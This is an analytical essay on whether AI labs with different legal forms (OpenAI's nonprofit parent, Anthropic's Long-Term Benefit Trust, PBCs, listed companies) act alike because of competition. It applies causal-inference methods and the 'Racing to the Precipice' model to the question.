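# Do AI Labs With Different Legal Structures Behave Alike?

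## The labs, their legal forms and the claim about them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Five of the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). They compete for the same customers, engineers and chips, but they started out under different legal forms, meaning their corporate types and the rules on who controls them. OpenAI's founders created a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders gave an outside trust the right to choose some of the company's directors. Google and Meta were ordinary listed companies long before they built chatbots. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace the unusual designs at OpenAI and Anthropic to the same worry, that a developer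 that cares only about profit will make unsafe choices whenever those are more profitable.

In 2024 and 2025 the labs nonetheless made similar moves. They opened their models to military use, loosened earlier safety commitments, and released reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and agents (which carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within months of one another. But their legal structures were less varied and less stable than they appear from their labels, so these similarities don't by themselves show that competition overrode the effects of legal form.

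The table compares the five labs in early 2024 and late 2026. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Lab and date | Legal form | Who appoints the board | Who can remove directors | What directors must weigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
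| OpenAI, early 2024 | Company with capped investor returns, under a nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's board, which picks its own successors | The same board | The nonprofit's mission: that artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | PBC under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, for every seat | The Foundation | The mission, shareholders and other stakeholders |
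| Anthropic, early 2024 | Private Delaware PBC | Stockholders for most seats; the Trust for a minority, starting with one of five | The Trust for its own seats, stockholders for theirs | Shareholders' finances, the people affected and the stated public purpose |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Listed Delaware PBC | The Trust for four seats of seven; a shareholder vote for three, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' hands | The Trust for its four, shareholders for the rest | Unchanged |
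| Google DeepMind, both dates | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for founders and insiders | The same shareholders | Shareholders' financial interests |
| Meta, both dates | Listed company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The same shareholders | Shareholders' financial interests |
| xAI, early 2024 | Private Nevada benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Society and the environment as well as shareholders |
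| xAI, late 2026 | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Holders of Class B shares for a majority, all shareholders for the rest; Musk controls both votes | Shareholders; only Class B holders can remove Musk as chairman | Shareholders' financial interests |

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary American company are expected to maximize shareholders' wealth, but under the business judgment rule, courts defer to their good-faith commercial decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. A board at Alphabet or Meta could therefore be cautious without breaking the law.

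A PBC's directors have a wider duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

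This could matter most in a takeover bid. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to own the company, rejecting his bid would have breached their duty, because he was offering far more than their advisers thought it was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could have weighed other considerations as well.

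That is more a permission than a requirement, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard the form as weak for that reason. It relies on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, which do little to stop a board from reciting the public purpose while pursuing profit. When reports emerged in 2024 that OpenAI might become a PBC without nonprofit control, they called the prospective status a "fig leaf." A PBC's board may be less careful than an ordinary company's, so the duty alone is a poor guide to how a lab will behave. The power to choose directors looks like a stronger influence, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic a separate body holds that power.

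### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that can choose a majority of Anthropic's board through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits. The Trust's designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached set milestones. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust's share rose to four.

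The Trust took a while to fill its board seats. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates its first actual majority to April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. A director left in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted three Trust appointees among six sitting directors in early October, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie.

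Trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the four in office at the time of the October filing were a global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management; they advise, and they choose the people who supervise management.

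Others can also overrule the trustees. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried approves of this because he thinks guardians who fear dismissal will push a little and then back off, which keeps the arrangement workable. Someone who wants the Trust to hold out against investors will see the same fact as a weakness. After the October filing, Mowshowitz read the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. Who holds that power matters because founders may share the Trust's purpose in a way that a pension fund does not.

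OpenAI's equivalent has stronger formal powers. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the entire board of the company beneath it, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly overseeing themselves.

### How the forms moved

OpenAI changed its legal form because it needed money. Donations to the original nonprofit fell short, so it created a subsidiary in which investors could earn a return up to a cap. In December 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and release it from the nonprofit's control. Its leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025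 the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control. The conversion went through that October, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in charge with equity worth about $130 billion. In Fried's view, the structure came from OpenAI doing the best it could at each step, given its first choice, and nobody ever judged it the best possible design.

Musk's lawyers registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard company and made it a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, a month later. In May 2024 xAI dropped the status without announcing it. It still described itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as one that summer. Specialists who study these companies missed the change for a year, which suggests that the status was producing little visible restraint. In February 2026 Musk made xAI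 part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares in June. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Musk controls the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on June 1, 2026 and publicly on October 26, and completed the share sale on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The new charter does not change the Trust's seats but adds a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share has no claim on profits and carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many shares Anthropic later issues. It lapses only if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days.

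The labs' legal forms share some features. SpaceX and Anthropic both describe themselves in their filings as "controlled companies", Nasdaq's term for firms in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such firms from some of its governance rules. Meta has the same status through Zuckerberg's votes, according to Multibagg AI's summary of a Reuters report. Alphabet also gives founders and insiders extra votes. Four of the five labs are now part of listed companies, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

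Not all of the changes have been in the same direction. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the control it had planned to give up, and Anthropic's Trust has more seats than it used to.

### How little variation is left

The five labs are poorly suited to testing whether legal form affects conduct. They don't include labs that differ in form but are similar in most other respects, or even one whose form changed while everything else stayed the same.

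When the parallel moves happened, Anthropic's Trust had not yet placed a majority of directors, so nothing Anthropic did in 2024 or 2025 can show that a Trust majority fails to restrain a company. xAI was a benefit corporation for only thirteen months, and Musk was in charge before, during and after. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI both before and after its October 2025 conversion, but the board exercising that control was largely new, installed after the old board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and then had to take him back. The comparison therefore sets one lab with a controlling nonprofit and one with a trust holding a minority of board seats against three that founders or ordinary shareholders controlled for nearly the whole period. With so few labs, one unusual decision at OpenAI or Anthropic could change the result.

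Even with more labs to compare, the effect of legal form would be hard to test. A clean test treats legal form as a fixed starting point and looks at what follows from it. But OpenAI changed its form to raise capital, and the need for capital is one of the pressures the form was supposed to resist. If competition changes both a lab's form and its behavior, the two will tend to change together whether or not the form has any effect of its own.

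### Shared staff, owners and suppliers

The five labs are also not independent cases. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, came from OpenAI, as Martin Cid Magazine recounts, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. Other OpenAI leaders, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, left to found companies. Fried and Reiter observe that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave the new company a guardian body like the Trust, although both had seen one up close. People who have worked together often share forecasts about the technology, and two labs with the same forecasts can reach the same decision in the same month without either responding to the other.

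The labs' ownership also overlaps. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic after the listing at 14.6% and that of Google, which runs a competing lab, at 13.4%. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft had long been OpenAI's main corporate backer and for a time held a nonvoting seat on its board. Nvidia had bought stakes in both OpenAI and xAI in 2024.

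These partners' Anthropic shares carry no vote on general matters, but their contracts could still give them influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it the money to pay for that equipment. Zinner seems right to caution that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a revenue target rewards growth whatever the charter says about humanity, even if no supplier applies pressure.

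Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, while Micron makes memory and TSMC makes chips for the whole industry. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Shared suppliers can also synchronize labs, because when a chipmaker releases a faster chip, several customers become able to train better models at about the same time.

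### The claim and its rivals

Competitive override is the claim that pressure from rivals makes labs act alike, whatever restraint their founders wrote into their legal form. In McDonnell and Rozenshtein's account, caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if Google or Microsoft proceeds without it. For-profit rivals can probably raise more money, and they can lure away engineers with pay or with the chance to build bigger systems sooner. A mission-driven lab can respond, but mostly by becoming more like its competitors, which undermines the case for having a special structure.

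The claim is that the labs acted alike and that rivalry was the reason. Evidence of convergence, meaning that labs that once differed became more alike over time, supports only the first part, because explanations other than rivalry also fit it.

One possible explanation is a common cause that affects all the labs at once and would make them change in similar ways even if none reacted to another. Examples include a government looking to buy AI, a technique that has become ready to use, and an investor with money in several labs.

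Another explanation is that the structures were too weak to bind anyone. On this view, a PBC duty that is hard to enforce and a trust without a board majority would have produced ordinary corporate behavior even without competitors.

Or legal structure may still have a small effect. Labs could make the same major decisions but differ in how soon they make them, what conditions they attach and what they refuse to do even when refusing hurts them. This possibility is the hardest to rule out, since a small effect is easy to miss when comparing only five companies.

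## How to tell reaction to rivals from a shared cause

Labs with very different legal forms did much the same things in 2024 and 2025. Something they had in common, most obviously competition with one another, may explain this, but the similarity alone doesn't prove it.

John Stuart Mill described this kind of reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the method of agreement. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, reduces it to letters. One case has the antecedents A, B and C, another has A, D and E, and both show the same effect. Only A is present in both, so A is the cause. Political scientists use the same logic in "most different systems" comparisons, where they pick cases that differ in as many ways as possible and yet end up alike. (Sekhon attaches that label to another of Mill's methods, but this is the usual meaning.)

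### What unlike labs doing the same thing can show

The argument is partly right, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a legal form always prevents some kind of conduct. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, while a nonprofit's board controlled the company, so nonprofit control was not enough to keep that ban in place.

The inference from there to competition is much weaker. Sekhon explains that Mill's method works only if the effect has a single possible cause, the cause always produces the effect, and there are no measurement errors. None of these conditions holds for the labs. Competition is only one of several things they have in common, since they also share suppliers, investors, former colleagues and the federal government as a large potential customer. Nobody thinks competition always produces the same behavior in every lab. And researchers have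 recorded legal form incorrectly, as when they missed xAI's change of status.

Mill himself ridiculed people who applied his methods to the affairs of nations and asked how something could have contributed to one country's prosperity when another had prospered without it. The same reasoning fails for labs. If Google were as careful as Anthropic without having a trust, the trust could still have affected Anthropic, because a company can have more than one reason to be careful.

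Sekhon recommends comparing probabilities, which changes the conclusion in his main example. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped to cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes collected evidence that counts heavily against this if a threat must be necessary or sufficient for a revolution. But Sekhon finds that her data support Skocpol if threats only make revolutions more likely. Similarly, nonprofit control could make a lab less likely to drop a safeguard without ruling it out. Testing this would require knowing how often labs with and without such control dropped safeguards when they had the chance. A list of parallel moves isn't enough, because it leaves out the occasions when labs kept their safeguards.

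A closer look at two labs doesn't get around the problem. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, defines a cause's effect on a case as the difference between what happened and what would have happened to that same case without the cause. Applied to OpenAI, the effect of the nonprofit parent is

(OpenAI's conduct with the parent) − (OpenAI's conduct without it).

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without its parent, so a researcher might use Meta's conduct instead. That gives the right answer only if the two match exactly.

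Seawright shows how hard it is to find two cases that differ only in the factor being studied, using two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. They had similar politics, similar wealth and overlapping social circles, but Koch was much more open about his views. This may be because Menard owns a chain of home improvement stores, which angry customers could boycott, while Koch's companies sold mostly to other businesses. But the two men also differed in family background, home city and philanthropy, and nobody knows how much any of these mattered. Even identical twins with different investments would differ in other ways that might matter, and OpenAI and Meta are far less alike than twins.

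Seawright still thinks such comparisons are worth making because they sharpen concepts and suggest what conditions make a cause matter more or less. That seems to be the right use for a comparison of the five labs too.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named the general difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) imagines watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image may cause the person to move, the person may cause the image to move, or both may respond to something else. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people couldn't tell which, however many such pairs they watched.

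Members of a group can behave alike because each responds to how common the behavior is in the group, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. They can also do so because they have similar characteristics and face similar circumstances, which he calls a correlated effect. Competitive override requires an endogenous effect, while a shared cause produces a correlated one.

Manski worked out the algebra in a paper that he published in 1993. With the terms changed to suit labs, and a term added for shared conditions, the model is

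conduct = *a* + *b* × (rivals' conduct) + *c* × (own legal form) + *d* × (shared conditions) + error

Conduct is a score for something a lab does, such as how freely it sells to the military. A higher score means less restraint. The terms on the right are as follows.

- *a* is the starting level, the score a lab would have if everything else were zero.
- *b* is how far a lab's score moves when its rivals' average score moves by one point.
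- *c* is the effect of the lab's own legal form. Legal form could be 1 if a nonprofit or trust picks most of the directors and 0 if it doesn't, in which case *c* is negative if such bodies restrain labs.
- *d* is the direct effect of conditions that all the labs face, such as a new technique or a large defense budget.
- The error covers whatever is peculiar to one lab at one time, like a chief executive's temperament.

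Now suppose that defense budgets grow and every lab's score goes up. To see what this reveals, take the average of the equation over all the labs. For simplicity, let "rivals' conduct" be the average for the whole group, as in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working paper behind the 1993 article. Average conduct then appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives

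average conduct = (*a* + *c* × average legal form + *d* × shared conditions) ÷ (1 − *b*),

provided that *b* is less than 1 and the errors average out to zero. A one-point rise in shared conditions therefore raises average conduct by *d* ÷ (1 − *b*).

Many pairs of values for *b* and *d* produce the same rise in average conduct. If *b* is 0 and *d* is 4, average conduct rises by 4 points, and no lab has reacted to its rivals. If *b* is 0.75 and *d* is 1, it also rises by 4 points, but the budget directly accounts for 1 point and the other 3 come from labs reacting to one another.

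Comparing labs with each other at one date can't separate rivalry from a shared cause either. When one lab's equation is subtracted from another's, the terms in *b* and *d* cancel, because both labs face the same group average and the same shared conditions. This leaves *c* times the difference in legal form, plus the errors. Comparing labs with different legal forms can therefore give some evidence on whether legal form matters, if the labs don't differ in other relevant ways.

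More observations of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Manski separates problems of statistical inference, which come from a limited sample, from problems of identification, which would remain with an unlimited one. The labs present both kinds of problem, but *b* and *d* would be just as hard to separate with a hundred labs moving in parallel as they are with five.

Researchers need something that changes the rivals' conduct without directly affecting the lab they are studying. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026), a paper on measuring peer influence, calls this "excluded variation" and treats it as indispensable unless researchers assume a particular mathematical form for the influence. Suppose a fire at one lab's data center delayed its next model by six months. If the other labs then took longer over their own safety tests, that would be good evidence of a positive *b*, since the fire gave them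 no other reason to slow down. It would no longer be good evidence if the fire also destroyed chips that all the labs were waiting for, which is a real worry because suppliers are so widely shared in this industry.

Dates help somewhat. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) measures how friends influence one another's purchases and uses the fact that a friend's purchase last week cannot be the result of one's own purchase this week. With dated records, the mirror problem affects only moves made in the same period. But if two labs respond to the same new technique and one is quicker, the slower one will still look like an imitator. Labs also plan launches months ahead and hear about each other's plans, so a lab can react to a rival's product before the public knows it exists. The date of a decision would be better evidence than the date of an announcement,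 but outsiders seldom know when a decision was made.

A researcher also needs to know beforehand which labs each lab treats as rivals. Manski's 1991 paper shows that researchers can't work out from people's behavior alone whom they compare themselves with. In his example, a researcher studying school achievement knows each student's ability and ethnicity. The data will be consistent with a model in which students follow the average achievement of others with the same ability and ethnicity, while ability has no direct effect. Under another choice of comparison group, the same data can be consistent with no peer influence at all. If OpenAI and Anthropic both held back from something, their conduct alone wouldn't show whether they did so because of their unusual structures or because each was watching the lab most like itself.

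### What competitive override requires

In the equation, competitive override requires a large positive *b* and a *c* close to zero, but these values are not sufficient, for two reasons.

*c* would also be close to zero if the legal form had never restrained anybody. The claim that rivals overrode the structure is stronger, because it implies that the structure would have worked without pressure from them. In that case *c* should be clearly negative when rivals hold back and shrink toward zero when they press ahead. The simple equation can't show this change because it treats *c* as a fixed number. Distinguishing an overridden structure from one that never worked requires evidence of how the lab behaved when the pressure was low.

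The other reason is that *b* covers every kind of response to rivals. A lab might follow another because it fears losing customers, or because it has concluded from the other lab's experience that the move is safe. Both raise *b*, but only the first is competitive pressure. If a lab responds to its rivals' recklessness by selling itself as the careful one, *b* can even be negative.

Nobody is likely to estimate *b* for AI labs with any precision. Manski's general advice for such cases is to start with what the data show under weak assumptions, accept a range of possible answers, and add stronger assumptions only while recognizing that each one makes the conclusion less credible. Some evidence can still narrow the range. For example, if a lab turned down a profitable contract that its rivals had accepted, *b* could not be the only thing that determines its behavior.

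### Ways that conduct can spread

Political scientists have studied a larger version of this puzzle. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, and over about the same period many governments privatized state companies and opened their economies to foreign capital. In *Introduction*, the opening paper in a set of studies on the subject, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) take as their null hypothesis that each government decided independently. They accept that shocks such as falling transport costs affected many countries at once, but argue that governments also looked at what others were doing when they decided how to respond. They describe four ways this can happen.

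Coercion occurs when a powerful party changes what weaker ones stand to gain or lose, as when the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful party, establish that it wanted the policy, and find that the countries most dependent on that party were the most likely to adopt the policy. For an AI lab, the powerful party might be a government, a cloud provider or a large investor. If such a party pushes all the labs in the same direction, its influence belongs in *d*, because the labs would move together even if they ignored one another.

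Competition works between equals. Simmons and colleagues argue that governments may prefer strict regulation and can keep it as long as their competitors do the same. Once one of them deregulates and attracts investment, for whatever reason, the rest have a strong incentive to follow, even if investors are wrong about the benefits. People fear that something similar will happen to AI labs' safety commitments. Simmons and colleagues criticize many studies for checking only whether countries exposed to world markets deregulate more. A proper test would check whether a country deregulates after its closest competitors do. For labs, that means checking whether a lab responds to the particular rival that is taking its customers or staff, since almost any explanation would predict that labs in a busy market change a lot.

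A lab can also learn from a rival. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, showed that letting a model work longer on a problem could improve its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model the following January. This kind of learning depends on results, so other labs should be more likely to follow after a visible success and less likely to after a visible failure. But Simmons and colleagues point out that people pay too much attention to a few conspicuous successes and that whole groups can learn the wrong lesson.

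A policy's results matter much less in emulation. Governments adopt a policy because countries they regard as their peers or betters have it, or because experts have made it the respectable thing to do. Many poor countries ratified treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries. A lab would be doing something similar if it published a safety framework because serious labs have one, but didn't hire the people to carry it out.

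Sociologists have a related list for organizations. In a 1983 article, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described how organizations in the same field come to resemble each other, a process they called isomorphism, and distinguished three kinds. Coercive isomorphism comes from law, regulation and dependence on others for money. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organizations copy others because they are uncertain what to do. Normative isomorphism comes from professions, as people with the same training move between employers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

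Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, describes how DiMaggio and Powell saw all of this at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding it relied on, and the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants, who recommended the same few models everywhere, told WNET to replace its small, autonomous departments with a more top-down organization. The station ended up looking like other broadcasters for reasons that had little to do with competing against them.

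DiMaggio and Powell meant their theory as an alternative to competition as an explanation for why organizations become alike. In a lecture, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) said that fierce competition makes organizations alike when it rewards and punishes them for performance, and that the three other pressures can do so when it doesn't. This suggests that the answer may differ by type of conduct. A customer can compare two coding agents in an afternoon, so competition should strongly influence products. Hardly anyone can tell whether a safety framework would prevent a disaster, and that uncertainty gives labs good reason to copy each other's documents.

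*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) argues that competition, like the other pressures that make organizations alike, can also drive them apart. Companies that sell nearly identical goods and compete on cost tend to converge, but companies that can make their products distinctive often look for a niche with less competition. An AI lab could do this by marketing itself to banks and hospitals as the cautious choice. So even proof of fierce competition among the labs wouldn't explain why they responded by becoming more similar.

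The labs may also have agreed to act alike. Simmons and colleagues treat the spread of policies as typically uncoordinated, so their four routes do not include explicit agreement. Companies can make a joint public pledge, adopt a common standard or reach a private agreement, and from outside the result may look the same as independent imitation. American courts face the same difficulty in antitrust cases and do not accept parallel conduct by itself as proof of an agreement.

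### What each explanation predicts

The rows on competition, learning, emulation and coercion adapt tests proposed by Simmons and colleagues. The other rows follow from the definitions. "Weak legal form" is the explanation that the legal structures never constrained anyone, whether or not the labs had rivals.

| Explanation | Order and timing | Reasons people give | Laggards | Conduct when rivals are not moving | Labs outside the US market |
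|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Soon after a close rival's move, fastest where customers can switch easily | Fear of losing customers, staff or funding | Lose ground until they follow | Holds back | Follow if they compete for the same customers |
| Learning | After a visible success, with time to study it | New evidence about what works | Doubt the evidence or find it irrelevant to them | Moves only if its own research persuades it | Follow once the results are public |
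| Emulation | After a prestigious lab moves, whether or not the move worked | Best practice, what responsible labs do | Have few ties to the prestigious labs | Little change | Follow if they admire the same labs |
| Coercion | After a demand, with the most dependent labs first | The demand, or some more flattering reason | Can afford to refuse | Moves if someone presses it | Unaffected unless the same party has power over them |
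| Explicit agreement | Together, or on a common schedule | The agreement, if it is public | Did not join | Waits for the others to commit | Unaffected unless they join |
| Common cause | Clustered after an outside change, with the readiest labs first | The outside change | Were less ready, or had less use for the change | Moves anyway | Move if the change reaches them |
| Weak legal form | When the move becomes profitable | Ordinary business reasons | Have less to gain | Moves anyway | Move when they have similar incentives |

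The column on what a lab does when its rivals aren't moving is the most useful for judging competitive override. Competition explains a lab's conduct well if the lab would have held back on its own. If it would have gone ahead anyway, a common cause or a weak legal form explains its conduct better. Periods without rivalry are hard to find in this industry, but every parallel move had a first mover, which had no rival's example to follow. Competition can still explain a first mover that wanted to get ahead or expected another lab to act soon. That explanation is looser, though, because almost anything a company does can be described as an attempt to get ahead.

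Comparing American labs with labs outside the American market helps to tell one shared cause from another. A Chinese lab can read the same research papers as an American one but can't realistically win a Pentagon contract. If Chinese and American labs adopt a technique at about the same time, a plausible reason is that the technology has become practical. If only American labs change their rules on military customers, demand from the American government looks like a more likely cause. The comparison is less useful for separating technology from rivalry, because Chinese labs also compete with American ones, especially for developers who can download a model from anywhere.

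A lab's stated reasons for a change deserve more suspicion than the table might suggest, because a manager who wants to abandon a burdensome promise can blame rivals whether or not they are the real reason. Statements made in advance are somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This shows that OpenAI expected it might react to a competitor, but not that any later change was such a reaction.

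More than one row can be true at once. In the same set of studies, Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, which points to competition. But countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund were also more likely to sign, and signings increased in years when the treaties were associated with more foreign investment, so coercion and learning may have contributed too. They found no sign of emulation between countries that shared a region, language or colonial past. They could separate these influences because they had many countries that signed at different times. Five labs over a couple of years are too few to do this statistically, so researchers have to rely more on the details of individual decisions.

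### Labs that drop out of the comparison

Staying at the frontier takes a lot of money and a willingness to keep going. A lab that declines to race falls behind and stops being a frontier lab, so anyone who studies frontier labs will find that all of them race.

Comparing only the labs that reached the frontier can hide the effect of a legal form. Suppose ten companies set out to build advanced AI, five with a legal form meant to restrain them and five without. The form leads four of the five restrained companies not to race. The fifth goes ahead, as do all five ordinary companies. A few years later there are six frontier labs, and the one with the unusual legal form behaves like the others. An observer would conclude that the form makes no difference, when it reduced the share of companies that raced from 100% to 20% among companies that had it.

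Studying only the companies that became frontier labs means choosing cases by their outcome, the same fault that Geddes found in Skocpol's work on revolutions. A better study would look at all the companies that might have become frontier labs, including those that gave up, shrank or turned to other work. That list would be hard to compile because companies seldom announce a decision not to build something.

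Competition can also make labs alike by driving some of them out. Beckert notes that theories of competitive convergence can rest on selection, where the market eliminates organizations with the wrong design, or on organizations recognizing a better design and adopting it. If selection were the only mechanism, no lab would have changed its conduct in response to a rival, and *b* would be zero for every lab, but competition would still have produced a group of labs that behave alike. A board at a surviving lab might keep all its promises without changing how the frontier as a whole behaves, because less scrupulous companies would do what it declined to do.

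### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to keep track of all this. It says that

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with even odds, 1 to 1, between competitive pressure and a common cause, and assumes for simplicity that one of them is the main explanation.

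This person learns that four labs loosened their rules on military use within a year. The chance of seeing this might be 60% if competition was the main cause, and also 60% if the cause was growing government demand. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Even a striking parallel that would have seemed surprising a few years before doesn't change the odds if both explanations predict it equally well.

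Next, suppose a leaked internal memo shows that a lab had scheduled eight weeks of safety testing, but managers cut it to two the day after a rival launched a competing model and gave the launch as their reason. Such a memo might have a 50% chance of turning up if competition was the main cause and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds that competition was the main cause move from even to 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%.

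A press release in which a lab blames rivals for the same decision would be much weaker evidence. Labs have reason to blame rivals either way, so the probability of such a statement might be 60% if the lab was reacting to rivals and 40% if a shared cause explained the decision. That would move even odds only to 1.5 to 1 in favor of reaction.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who had thought a common cause four times as likely as competition would favor competition by only 5 to 4 after reading the memo. Counting the memo twice would also be a mistake. If a second document merely repeated it, multiplying by 5 again would turn even starting odds into 25 to 1 based on what is really one piece of evidence. News reports about AI labs often rely on the same few documents and anonymous employees, so ten articles that blame the race may contain little more evidence than one.

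## Models of racing and of mission-driven companies

Theory can show what would have to be true for competition to override the effect of a lab's legal structure, though it can't show why the labs behaved as they did. Some economists and philosophers have modeled developers racing to build a powerful AI. Others, along with legal scholars, have studied how companies with a social purpose come to abandon it.

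### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that later papers still build on. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI under these rules.

- Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum, µ. Chance decides it, and every number in the range is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
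- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

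The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. So the stronger team has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The weaker team can't beat that even with no precautions. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

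In general, when everyone knows the capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team could still win with a level just under 0.3, but that would be worth slightly less to it than letting its rival win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

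These figures are for one pair of capabilities. Averaged over all the capabilities that *n* teams might have, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ ÷ (*e* × (*n* + 1)),

as long as µ is no larger than *e*. For two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, this gives 1 − 1/3, or 67%. The table applies this and the paper's other formulas to a maximum capability of 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
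|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
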